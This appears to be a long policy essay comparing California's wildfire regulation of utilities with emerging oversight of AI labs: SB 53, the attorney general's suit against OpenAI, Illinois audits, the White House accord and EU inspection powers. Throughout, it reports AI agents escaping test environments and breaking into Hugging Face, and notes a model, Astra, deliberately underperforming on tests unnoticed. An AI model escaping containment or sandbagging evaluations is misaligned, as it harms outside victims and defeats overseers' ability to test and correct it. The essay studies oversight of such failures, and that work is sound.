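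That reply covers only part of the allegation, because the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, according to The Midas Project. OpenAI could have assigned the tiers privately, but the law still requires it to publish a summary of its assessments with each new model. The public evidence seems to favor The Midas Project, although OpenAI may have records that would change this.

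An outsider could find this omission by reading two public documents. Judging whether OpenAI's safeguards for Astra were good enough is much harder and probably more important. CPUC staff likewise found it easier to show that PG&E was missing records than that it had missed hazards. If California enforced SB 53 only where the evidence is easy to get, it would mostly catch missing paperwork.

Even so, the missing tiers may matter. If OpenAI had rated its models for loss of control in June, weeks before the break-in, it would have had to write down how likely they were to escape and what it was doing to prevent that. This might not have stopped the break-in, but someone would have had to consider the risk and sign off on the assessment.

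Three violations could cost OpenAI at most $3 million. That is a small penalty for a company of its size to pay for skipping an assessment, so the bad publicity from a ruling would probably matter more.

### The attorney general's lawsuit

In September, Bonta opened an investigation into the break-in. His office served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30. It also announced that it was monitoring whether the rest of the industry was obeying California law (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

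Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. The California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the safeguards needed to protect the public, and of misleading people about it. The complaint's caption cites two older California laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. Bonta can use those two laws whether or not the break-in was a critical safety incident.

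The unfair competition law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but that it failed to notice its agents' escape. If he can prove this, the case would hold a company to its public statements about safety, even where no safety law applies.

Bonta's complaint criticizes OpenAI for deliberately removing protections from models while it trains and tests them. A lab often has a good reason to do this, because it can't measure how well a model hacks if the model refuses to do it. The stronger criticism is that OpenAI tested such models in an environment they could leave and didn't notice when they left. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Bonta compared the duty to the one that applies to cars and toys. Carmakers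 also crash cars deliberately to test them, but they do it away from other drivers.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified. He has a point, since Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's announcement. But OpenAI could still have misled the public, as the suit charges, even if other labs had the same problem. Pusateri also said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since July.

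The penalties are hard to predict. Bonta wants $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once, the total would be $400,000, less than half of SB 53's maximum for a single violation. But California courts have sometimes counted each misled customer separately, which could make the total enormous for a company with so many users. Bonta also wants a court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations and change how it tests models. The testing order could matter most, since PG&E improved its tree work under a judge who could keep changing its obligations.

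The four nonprofits filed their own suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX the same month, also under the unfair competition law. They can't sue for SB 53 penalties. Unlike Bonta, private plaintiffs under the unfair competition law also have to show that they lost money or property.

### How much the state can verify

A week before Bonta sued, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), the most detailed guide so far to implementing SB 53. The report defends the law's basic approach. AI changes so quickly that a government that acts early may lock in bad rules, while one that waits may leave people unprotected. SB 53 is meant to help by producing evidence. It relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the results, and the report says it "empowers government bodies to verify industry claims".

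ARI's view that the law lacks a systematic way to verify compliance fits the events of 2026 better. Hugging Face noticed the attack, OpenAI announced it, and a watchdog group found the missing tiers. The state later learned of more than 80 incidents through an attorney general's investigation, which began after the break-in was widely known. SB 53's reporting section requires the Office of Emergency Services to review what companies submit, but it doesn't provide for inspectors to examine a lab's records.

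The disagreement is partly about timing. The Carnegie report describes SB 53 as a first step and says California still needs to improve how it evaluates AI systems and ensure the government learns enough about serious incidents. It also leaves basic questions open, including how detailed the labs' frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. Newsom, too, said the bill "does a little, not enough", according to ARI.

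Some of the report's contributors have since moved to organizations with a stake in these questions. One writer now works at the Office of Emergency Services. Another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also helped lead Newsom's expert group, is at Anthropic, and the adviser Dean Ball is at OpenAI. This doesn't make their advice wrong, and the state may benefit from hiring someone who has studied the law closely. But few people understand both frontier AI and regulation, and the labs can usually pay them more than California can. Cal Advocates worried about evaluators who hoped for later work from the utilities, and the state will have to consider the same problem if it relies on outside experts to check AI labs.

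Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will report annually on critical safety incidents. Under the current definition of such incidents, its first report could truthfully list none, even though AI agents broke into Hugging Face and an Australian government database during the year it covers.

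## Outside audits and government inspection of AI labs

A California report listing no incidents would be more convincing if someone outside the labs had also looked for incidents and found none. Illinois will require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to examine their models itself, and six companies have promised the White House they will hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. These arrangements differ most in who chooses the auditor and what happens after a bad result.

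| | Illinois SB 315 | New York RAISE Act | White House accord | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | The developer | No audit required | The developer | The Commission, which can also do the work itself |
| Who pays | The developer | No audit required | Presumably the developer | Presumably the Commission |
| What the auditor may see | Everything "reasonably necessary" for the audit | No audit required | Not specified | The model, including source code |
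| Who reads the result | The developer, then the state and the public with redactions | Officials and the public see only the developer's own reports | A committee of the company's board | The Commission |
| What can follow a bad finding | A lawsuit for up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation | The committee sees that the company fixes the problem | Orders to restrict or withdraw the model, and fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

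New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Like SB 53, it relies on companies' reports about themselves, but it gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), while California allows 15 days. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, so officials there may depend on the companies even more than California's do. A short deadline also helps little if a company doesn't notice the incident or decides that it doesn't count.

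### What an Illinois auditor would check

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the governor's signature, would require the auditor to have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and the developer couldn't make payment depend on the audit's result.

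The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The report must also describe the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it.

It is less clear how much of the law the audit covers. Skadden says it checks compliance with the law's obligations in general, while Wilson Sonsini says it checks compliance with the law's framework requirements. The engrossed text supports the narrower reading, because it limits the audit to the section on frameworks and puts incident reporting in a different section. An auditor would still have some reason to ask about incidents, since a framework must explain how the company identifies and responds to them. But it is easier to check that a company has a procedure for finding incidents than to check whether it reported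 all of them.

An Illinois audit would probably have caught that OpenAI's reports seem to be missing risk tiers, because the company's own framework called for them. It would help less in deciding whether a model that refuses 91.5% of trick requests is safe enough to release. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees the audits as a shift toward making companies demonstrate that their safety processes "are actually operating as intended". This improves on self-attestation, but the developer still writes the framework that describes those processes.

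The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, and send the redacted copy to the state. It can remove trade secrets and details that would endanger its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If officials ask for the auditor's report, the developer may still redact it on the same grounds. The bill exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from public records requests, so lawmakers seem to have expected officials to obtain some of them, but the audit section does not guarantee that anyone in government will read the full report.

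A bad report carries no penalty of its own. The attorney general would have to sue over the underlying violation, such as a failure to follow the framework, and could use the report as evidence. This is still better than California's system, where the attorney general has no regular source of evidence from inside the companies.

### Auditors by New Year's Eve

The White House accord is much faster than the Illinois law because it is voluntary. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it with President Trump on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that each company agreed to set up internal controls on its models and a team to check that the controls work. An outside "auditor or evaluator" then assesses the controls, and independent directors receive the findings. Trump called the accord morally binding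 and said AI companies should police themselves.

The companies and the White House set dates in December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Each company is to hire its auditor by December 31. By January 31, it is to have minimum internal standards for its controls and aims to hold a meeting of the board committee that reviews compliance. They set no date for finishing an audit.

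The deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before the deadline for the standards that the auditor would presumably use. An auditor hired early can learn how the company works, but the company may also be tempted to ask the auditor to help write the standards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that a firm's objectivity deserves scrutiny if it helped design the controls it reviews.

More broadly, Desai complains that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what makes one independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could keep the promise by giving a specialist team six months with its internal records, or by paying consultants to interview a few managers. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments, so she has a commercial interest in formal qualifications for assessors, but she is right that these definitions are missing.

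In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) treats the accord as a path toward self-regulation and in many ways a positive step. The accord's speed is a good argument for it, since Illinois won't require an audit until 2028. In January, each company should also be able to name its auditor and say what the auditor may examine, which gives the public something to check. If a company exaggerated the independence of its audits, a state might be able to sue it for misleading the public, as California has sued OpenAI.

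### What the European Commission can do

Under Articles 91 and 92 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from a lab and evaluate its model, either itself or through independent experts it appoints, without waiting for the lab to hire an auditor. It can request access through the model's API or other technical means, including source code. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

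The European Commission can evaluate a model if the company's documents don't settle whether it complies. It can also do so to investigate a serious risk across the EU, particularly after a warning from its scientific advisory panel. But it has no schedule of inspections, so a model that nobody has complained about might never be inspected. The CPUC has a schedule for auditing utilities, although it often falls behind.

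The EU's penalties are far larger than those in Illinois. A company with €10 billion in annual revenue could face a fine of up to €300 million, and the Commission can fine a company for refusing access to a model as well as for breaking the underlying rules. The Commission can also take a model off the market, which may worry a lab even more. But a regulator may not use its powers, as the CPUC's record on audit penalties shows.

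The Act also exempts research, testing and development of a model before the model goes on the market. It is unclear whether the exemption covers an agent that leaves a test and breaks into another company's systems. If it does, the Commission could inspect a lab's products in detail and still have trouble investigating the experiments that led to the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

### How much an auditor needs to see

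An auditor appointed by the government is more independent, but may still see only what the company chooses to show. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Several of the contributors work for organizations that test AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. These organizations could gain work from the proposal, but they also have direct experience of what labs let outsiders see.

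| Level | What the auditor relies on | Where the proposal would use it |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company, mostly about a particular AI system | A baseline for all frontier AI, matching the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | More nonpublic information and fewer of the company's own statements, with risks across the whole company in view | A near-term goal for the most advanced companies |
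| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions about the company's systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a lab says it tests dangerous models only in sealed environments. At AAL-1, an auditor might read the lab's description of the environment and run some tests on a model the lab provides. At AAL-2, the auditor might also examine network settings and activity logs and interview the engineers who built the environment. The auditor would then have a fair chance of finding a misconfigured connection to the internet.

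The higher levels deal with a lab that is trying to hide something. The auditor would need to know that the logs were complete and that the lab wasn't running the same model somewhere else without protections. Brundage and colleagues say auditors may need records of how a company allocates its computing power. Those records could help expose a large secret experiment, which would use a lot of computing power. But the auditor would have to trust the records, which is partly why these levels are so hard to reach.

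None of the four sets of rules requires a particular assurance level. Illinois's access clause might support something like AAL-2, but only for the questions the law covers.

Audits of AI labs also go out of date quickly. A hook on a tower wears slowly, but a lab can replace its best model within months, so a yearly report could describe models that customers no longer use. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. They propose periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions, and extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident.

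### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An auditor can have excellent access and still write a false report to keep a client. The best experimental evidence on this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where some industrial plants had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the state's environmental regulator.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different audit system for two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to the new system and left the other 240 in the old one.

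At the 233 plants, the researchers changed several things at once. They assigned the auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Technicians then repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter (airborne soot and dust). Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, which honest errors would be unlikely to produce.

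Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard. The plants' pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The reductions came mostly from the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk of action by the regulator.

Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants where someone other than the plant assigned and paid them. Differences in honesty between auditors therefore can't fully explain the result. A licensing exam or a character check would probably have improved reporting much less than changing who paid the auditors.

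### From factories to AI labs

An AI auditor who wants next year's contract has much the same reason to be lenient as the pollution auditors in Gujarat did. Cal Advocates had the same worry about the evaluators that utilities hire. The Gujarat result is therefore good evidence against letting labs choose their auditors, at least when the auditors depend on those contracts. Some AI evaluators are nonprofits whose value rests on their reputation, so the pressure on them may be weaker.

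Illinois addresses only part of this problem. Its bill would ban paying an auditor for a favorable result, but a lab could still replace an auditor whose findings it dislikes the next year. A small change could bring the state much closer to the Gujarat system. The engrossed bill already charges large developers for the cost of administering the law. Illinois could add audit costs to that charge, then assign and pay the auditors itself.

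Repeat measurements would be harder to copy in AI audits. A technician can return to a chimney with the same kind of instrument and compare the reading with a legal limit. An AI auditor's conclusion that a company "substantially complied" isn't based on a measurement like that. A second team could rerun a test on the same version of a model, or review the same logs, and compare results, but it could not easily check a judgment that the company's safeguards were adequate.

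Gujarat's auditors also seem to have known that many of their readings were false, so paying them to tell the truth worked. Such payments would not have helped PG&E's inspectors find a worn hook that they couldn't see from the ground. If AI auditors miss a danger because nobody knows how to test for it, assigning them at random won't help them find it.

The cleaner air also depended on the regulator. Plants had a reason to cut pollution because the state could punish the worst offenders once it had honest readings. Under the White House accord, a truthful report goes to the company's own board, which faces no legal penalty for ignoring it. Independently paid AI auditors could reasonably be expected to write better reports, but there is much less reason to expect a similar improvement in the labs' conduct.

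Finally, the experiment tested the changes together, so it doesn't show how much random assignment would achieve without the central pool or the repeat visits. A government that adopted only one of these changes might get a much smaller benefit.

### Objections to mandatory audits

The most practical objection is that few people can do the work. Brundage and colleagues call for rapid growth in the number of auditors but worry that audits could become "a checkbox exercise". Desai points out that people who understand models often lack experience in checking a company's internal controls, and that accountants and security assessors have the opposite problem. Under the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), part of the EU's code of practice for AI developers, a company that signs the code must generally use outside evaluators for its riskiest models, but it can go without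 them if it searches and can't find qualified ones.

Illinois has partly addressed the shortage of auditors by waiting until 2028 to require audits and covering only the largest developers. So few companies need only a few audit teams, and firms with different skills can work together. The shortage is a bigger problem for auditors' independence. If only four or five organizations can audit a frontier lab, most of them will already have worked for several labs, as METR has. Requiring people to wait before moving between a lab and an auditor would shrink the pool further, and assigning auditors at random does little when there are so few to choose from.

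Labs also worry that audits could expose their secrets. Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the lab's safeguards, and an auditor with copies of sensitive files gives hackers another target. Brundage and colleagues answer that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security testers they hire to break into their systems. An auditor can also read the most sensitive files at the lab instead of taking copies.

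Illinois follows that approach. Under the engrossed bill, a developer can require auditors to review material on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. This should protect the weights, which auditors seldom need to remove. But an auditor without good notes will find it hard to defend a finding that the company disputes, and the bill names no neutral person to decide whether a restriction is excessive. A state official with a security clearance could do that without making the developer's secrets public.

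The hardest objection to answer is that nobody agrees on what a safe lab looks like. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but these are much better developed for company accounts than for frontier models. Detailed state standards written now could lock in tests that become useless within a year, but without them each auditor could choose an easy standard.

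Before anyone settles this, auditors can establish whether a lab ran the tests it described, left out bad results or connected a test environment to the internet, because these are questions of fact. Filip's team began similarly, by comparing PG&E's tree work with the company's own instructions, and Filip later criticized some of the company's standards as too weak. An AI auditor with the same freedom to criticize could help develop better standards.

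Brundage and colleagues also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modeled on the board that oversees the auditors of U.S. public companies. The nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. It could update those standards faster than a legislature could amend a law. But it would have to avoid relying too heavily on staff from the few firms it supervised, which would be hard while so few people know the field.

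### Reporting incidents between audits

A yearly audit can't catch a break-in that happens the week after it ends, so governments also need prompt reports of incidents, including some that do no harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) studies reporting systems in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicine, and distinguishes four stages at which someone could report a problem. The examples below apply these stages to a power line and an AI test.

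| Stage | On a power line | In an AI test |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A hook is badly worn | A test environment has an open connection to the internet |
| Situation | Strong wind pulls on the worn hook | The lab puts a model with hacking skills in that environment |
| Near miss | The hook breaks and sparks fall on wet ground | The model reaches the internet but does no damage |
| Harm event | The sparks start a fire | The model breaks into another company |

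California's definitions mostly apply only after severe harm has occurred. Illinois's engrossed bill lists the same four kinds of critical safety incident. If Illinois officials read them as California's did, the bill's 72-hour deadline would not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in. The 72 hours do start at a better point, when the company has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the company can't wait until it is certain.

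The EU's code of practice has a lower threshold for cyberattacks. Companies that sign it commit to reporting a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days, whether or not anyone is hurt. A breach like the one at Hugging Face seems to qualify, although the research exemption could again cause a dispute.

Wei and Heim found that industries rarely use one system both to learn from incidents and to punish companies for them. An engineer who fears a fine or a lawsuit is less likely to voluntarily report a near miss. Wei and Heim suggest that governments may need separate systems. For AI labs, this could mean mandatory reports of serious incidents, with penalties for hiding them, and a confidential channel for near misses. In 2026, Energy Safety recommended such a channel for the utilities.

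Governments also learn more if they collect reports from several kinds of people. Wei and Heim cite Dolbeer's 2015 estimate that U.S. aviation reporting systems captured 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7%. The Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary programs for different groups of workers, including pilots, flight attendants and technicians.

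The victim of an AI incident may be the most useful source of a report. Illinois will take reports from the public, but under the engrossed bill officials must review developers' reports and "may" review the rest. They could ignore a report from a company like Hugging Face, which knew about the attack on its systems before OpenAI did.

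## Which utility failures carry over to AI labs and which do not

Two of the utilities' failures have already recurred at AI labs in much the same form. Tests missed a danger because of how they worked, and a reporting rule left out an incident that most people would have wanted to hear about. Other failures carry over only partly, and two cannot yet be judged because the labs have not faced the kind of oversight that produced them.

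### Seven failures compared

In the table, a strong match means a similar failure has happened at a lab for similar reasons. A partial match means only some of the causes are present. "Unproven" means the labs don't yet have enough of a record to judge.

| Failure | At the utilities | At the AI labs | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inspection method can't detect the hazard | 88 patrols and inspections of a line missed a worn hook | Anthropic's first search of its records missed one of four break-ins | Strong |
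| The hazard falls outside the reporting category | Edison never classed a line idle since 1971 as abandoned | California decided that the Hugging Face break-in wasn't reportable | Strong |
| Companies count activity instead of risk | PG&E beat its mileage target in less risky places | Anthropic's old schedule favored frequent tests over thorough ones | Partial |
| Records are missing or false | A tree company reported work it had not done | OpenAI's reports on three releases lack the risk tiers in its framework | Partial |
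| The state certifies a plan instead of its results | Utilities with seriously deficient plans got certificates | Labs must publish a framework, but no US agency certifies it | Partial |
| Verification comes years late | The state ruled on PG&E's 2020 plan in 2023 | Illinois will not require audits until 2028 | Unproven |
| The regulator can't afford to refuse | The CPUC suspended a $200 million fine while PG&E was seeking financing | No US agency has to approve a lab's framework | Unproven |

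The inspection failure carries over most closely. PG&E could have doubled its helicopter patrols and still missed worn metal hidden by other metal. A lab can likewise repeat a test many times and miss what a better test would find. Labs may be worse off than utilities, because a tester who suspects that a model has some unknown skill may not know where to start, while an engineer who suspects worn hooks knows which towers to climb.

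Reporting rules failed in both industries because someone had to decide in advance which events mattered. Until 2014, California's utilities had to report only fires larger than 100 acres, according to Joseph's *Case study* (2023), which looks at the utilities for lessons about AI safety standards. Safety advocates asked the CPUC in 2008 to require a report on every fire that a utility's equipment started. PG&E and Edison objected, and the change took six years. Small fires are far more common than large ones and often have the same causes, so the old rule left much of the evidence about failing equipment unreported. SB 53's threshold similarly leaves out cases where an AI agent escapes a test without injuring anyone. But OpenAI has been more cooperative than PG&E and Edison were, since it asked California for a lower threshold a month after it disclosed the break-in.

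The problem of counting activity carries over only partly to AI labs, because nobody has set them a target like PG&E's 1,800 miles of tree work. Anthropic's testing schedule created a similar temptation, but Anthropic wrote the schedule itself and could change it. The problem could grow if auditors find it easier to count tests than to judge them.

There is fairly good evidence that AI labs leave things out of their records. OpenAI left out risk tiers and, if California's attorney general is right, most of its loss-of-control incidents. The evidence that labs falsify records is much weaker, and nothing like the alleged faking of PG&E's gas records seems to have emerged about a lab's safety tests. Labs do have a similar motive, though, because a bad result can delay a valuable product.

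California's certificate gives a utility legal protection partly in return for an approved plan. A lab gets no such protection for publishing a framework under SB 53, so a weak framework doesn't shield it in the same way. Checking a company against a document it wrote does carry over, and is mostly what Illinois's auditors will do. The two cases would be much more alike if lawmakers gave labs that follow their own frameworks a cap on damages or a presumption that they acted reasonably.

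California is still slow to reach verdicts on utilities. In July, Lutz (2026) reported in *PG&E faces $22M penalty for Mosquito Fire under proposed agreement* on a penalty for a fire that burned in 2022. The state has moved faster on AI so far, suing OpenAI less than four months after the company announced the break-in. But that suit was a response to a public scandal, and nobody knows how long a routine review of a lab would take, because the mandatory reviews haven't started.

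The last row of the table is about dependence. Experts told Joseph that Energy Safety would be very reluctant to deny a large utility its certificate, and by October 2023 the agency had never done so. A denial could raise the utility's borrowing costs, which customers might end up paying. Utility executives make a related argument when they ask for relief from wildfire costs. In October 2026, PG&E's chief executive, Patti Poppe, warned that legislative inaction would get "increasingly expensive for our customers" (DiGangi 2026, *PG&E needs wildfire policy reform to manage tail risk, CEO says*).

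A household in PG&E's territory can't easily get another company to run its power lines, but most businesses can switch to another lab's model. A regulator would therefore do less harm by blocking one model than by bankrupting a utility. That could change if hospitals and government agencies built their work around a single lab's systems, or if every leading model had the same defect. Joseph raised the possibility of such dependence in 2023.

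### Power lines that stay put and models that don't

Filip's team could check PG&E's tree work because trees stay in place. For an AI model, there is no agreed list of hazards to sample from. When Holden Karnofsky invited people to write case studies of safety standards in other industries, a reader's reply in *seeking paid case studies on standards* warned that "no one really knows how to verify" that a sufficiently powerful AI system is safe, and that experts disagree about what evidence would be enough.

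This difference is real but easy to exaggerate, because a utility can count its poles and wires but not all the ways they might start a fire. Before the Eaton Fire, Edison gave little weight in its wildfire plan to current induced in an idle line, so re-inspecting a sample of its finished work would probably not have exposed that danger. Re-inspection works for hazards that somebody has already identified. AI labs probably have more unidentified hazards than utilities do, so re-inspection can cover less of their risk. Auditors can still sample whatever is countable at a lab, such as test runs, network connections and lists of who has access to a model.

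Unlike a hook, which wears at the same rate whether or not anyone is looking at it, a model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Astra showed that it could deliberately do badly on a test without being noticed. That makes it more important to monitor models in use and investigate incidents afterward, two of the three kinds of oversight described in the UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* In December 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) reported that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

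AI also changes much faster than a power grid. The line that started the Camp Fire was 97 years old, and PG&E's five-year inspection interval was about a twentieth of that. An annual audit of OpenAI that ended in June 2026 would have missed the full version of GPT-5.6 and Astra, both of which came out within the next three months.

AI failures can be easier to investigate than utility failures because a lab can keep an exact copy of a model, along with records of what it did, and let investigators repeat a test hundreds of times. The model won't give the same answer every time, but investigators can measure how often the failure recurs. PG&E's hook could break only once, and Envista never got to examine the pieces. Investigators lose this advantage if the lab deletes the records or keeps outsiders from seeing them, and SB 53 doesn't provide for state inspectors to examine them.

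### Liability, customers and competitors

California's courts made utilities liable for wildfire damage regardless of fault because the utilities have state-protected monopolies (Gradwohl, 2020). AI labs have no protected monopoly, so a court would have little reason to extend the doctrine to them. A legislature could still impose strict liability on AI labs for some other reason.

The type of liability affects how much a company wants to know. A utility has to pay for a fire even if it didn't know about the danger. But if a lab faces only negligence claims, and it releases a model its staff have described in writing as dangerous, that record is evidence against it, so some lawyers might prefer that staff not write such things down. The contrast is imperfect, because a utility's records also matter when the CPUC decides whether customers or shareholders will pay for a fire.

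Liability also deters less once the damage exceeds what a company can pay. PG&E filed for bankruptcy in 2019 facing as much as $30 billion in claims, and the worst AI accidents people worry about would do far more damage. A lab's shareholders can't lose more than the lab is worth, so strict liability would give them little more reason to prevent a $10 trillion disaster than a $1 trillion one.

Utilities can charge their customers for much of what they spend on prevention. San Diego Gas & Electric (SDG&E) put the cost of its 2023 through 2025 wildfire plan at $2.26 billion, 29% more than it had spent in the previous three years (CPUC, 2023). In December 2026 the CPUC approved higher SDG&E rates to reimburse the company for wildfire prevention and gas pipeline safety (Trevellyan, 2026, *State regulators approve SDG&E rate hike starting next year*).

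A lab that spent another $500 million on safety could raise its prices too, but some of its customers would probably leave for a rival. Competition is also the main reason Anthropic gave for dropping its promise to pause. But a lab's customers can also leave after a safety scandal, which few of PG&E's could do after the Camp Fire. It isn't clear which effect is stronger, though customers can compare prices and abilities much more easily than safety.

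Monopoly regulation distorts how California's utilities spend money. They earn a profit on equipment they buy, but not on work such as inspections and tree trimming. If they spend less on that work than the CPUC allowed, they can keep the difference. This gives them a reason to bury a power line even when inspecting a tower or covering a bare wire would reduce risk more for the same money. Joseph cites an Edison study which found that a dollar spent covering bare lines reduced wildfire risk four times as much as a dollar spent burying them. AI labs don't have this incentive, but they have a stronger incentive than utilities to finish testing quickly, because a rival may release its model first.

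### San Diego Gas & Electric after 2007

SDG&E is the best evidence that a California utility can regulate itself. Investigations that the CPUC later cited found that its equipment ignited three fires in October 2007. The fires destroyed more than 1,300 homes and killed two people. Over the next decade, SDG&E spent $1.5 billion on measures including replacing wooden poles with steel ones, hiring meteorologists and building about 200 weather stations, the Associated Press (2019) reported. *SDG&E Investment Since 2007 Has Reduced Wildfire Risk* (Raftery, 2025) reports that the utility now also has drones, satellite measurements of vegetation dryness, and its own firefighting team.

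Caroline Winn, then the company's chief operating officer, told the Associated Press that there had been no blueprint for any of this. She had evacuated her own home in 2007, and some employees' homes were damaged or destroyed. Preventing fires became a "rallying call", she said. This is an executive's account of her own company's motives, so it deserves some caution. Buying steel poles doesn't prove much about those motives, since a utility earns a profit on them.

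Shutting off the power in dangerous winds is better evidence, because it earns the utility nothing and makes customers angry. SDG&E asked to do this in 2008, but the CPUC refused and did not begin to allow it until 2012. SDG&E started the shutoffs in 2013 and kept using them despite what Winn called "fierce opposition from the public". A company that wanted only to look safe would probably have chosen something more popular.

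Liability does not fully explain why SDG&E changed. All three large utilities had faced inverse condemnation since 1999, but only SDG&E overhauled its system this early. In 2012 the CPUC required SDG&E and Edison to write fire prevention plans, but it let PG&E make a "good faith" judgment about whether it needed one. PG&E decided it didn't, and sent in a six-page summary of its fire prevention measures. Even after its equipment started a fire that killed two people in 2015, PG&E had no full wildfire plan until state law required one.

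The order of events at SDG&E also counts against explaining its improvements by money alone. In 2009 the company agreed to pay the state $14.3 million to settle accusations of shoddy maintenance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SDG&E to pay the state $14.3 million after brush fires in 2007*. That is less than 1% of what it spent on prevention over the decade. In 2017 the CPUC made the company absorb more than $379 million in uninsured costs from the fires instead of passing them on to customers, according to the columnist Elias (2018). But SDG&E had already been improving its system for years, so that decision can't have prompted it to start.

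Fear of such a bill might have. Homeowners and public agencies sued SDG&E soon after the fires, and it must have known that another disaster would bring more lawsuits. But it fought for years to charge customers for the 2007 costs, which suggests it had some hope of winning. SDG&E's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2019) asked the U.S. Supreme Court whether a state could impose strict liability on a private utility without ensuring that customers shared the cost. The court declined to hear the case.

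The most plausible explanation combines several causes. SDG&E's managers had lived through a disaster that their own equipment helped cause, they expected to be sued if it happened again, and they could charge customers for much of the work. SDG&E is also the smallest of the three large utilities, so its system was easier to overhaul. With only one company to study, we can't reliably tell which cause mattered most.

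It is also hard to say how much safer SDG&E became. The company seems to have avoided another disaster on the scale of 2007, but such disasters are rare. If its chance of causing one had been 5% every year, it would still have had a 38% chance of avoiding one for the next 19 years. Even at 15% a year, its chance of avoiding one would have been nearly 5%. In 2020, after SDG&E had been making improvements for more than a decade, Energy Safety still found at least one serious deficiency in the company's wildfire plan.

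The Norte Fire of October 2026 may test SDG&E's reputation. It burned 570 acres in Orange County and destroyed homes, according to Times of San Diego's *Lawsuit blames San Diego Gas & Electric equipment for fire* (2026). SDG&E acknowledged that one of its lines had an outage around the time the fire began but denied there was any basis for blaming its equipment. A fire can cause an outage as well as result from one, so the timing alone is weak evidence of what started the fire. *SDG&E sued over Norte Fire in San Clemente* (Murga, 2026) reports a claim that the company had failed to maintain equipment on one of its circuits.

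The Hugging Face break-in was a scare for AI labs, but it was far less serious than the 2007 fires. It led OpenAI to pause one kind of training for two weeks and to ask for a stronger law. SDG&E kept working on wildfire safety for more than a decade, and it will take years to see whether any lab sustains its own safety work that long. The labs will have to do so without a monopoly or a state commission that lets them recover the cost.

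SDG&E's work also gave regulators something to compare the other utilities against. In 2023 Energy Safety told PG&E to compare its treatment of hazardous trees with SDG&E's and Edison's, and to explain any differences. A state could ask AI labs for similar comparisons even if it didn't know enough to write its own technical standards. For example, Anthropic's trustees can order an external review, so a state could ask OpenAI why nobody outside its management can do the same.

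### An earlier case study for AI standards

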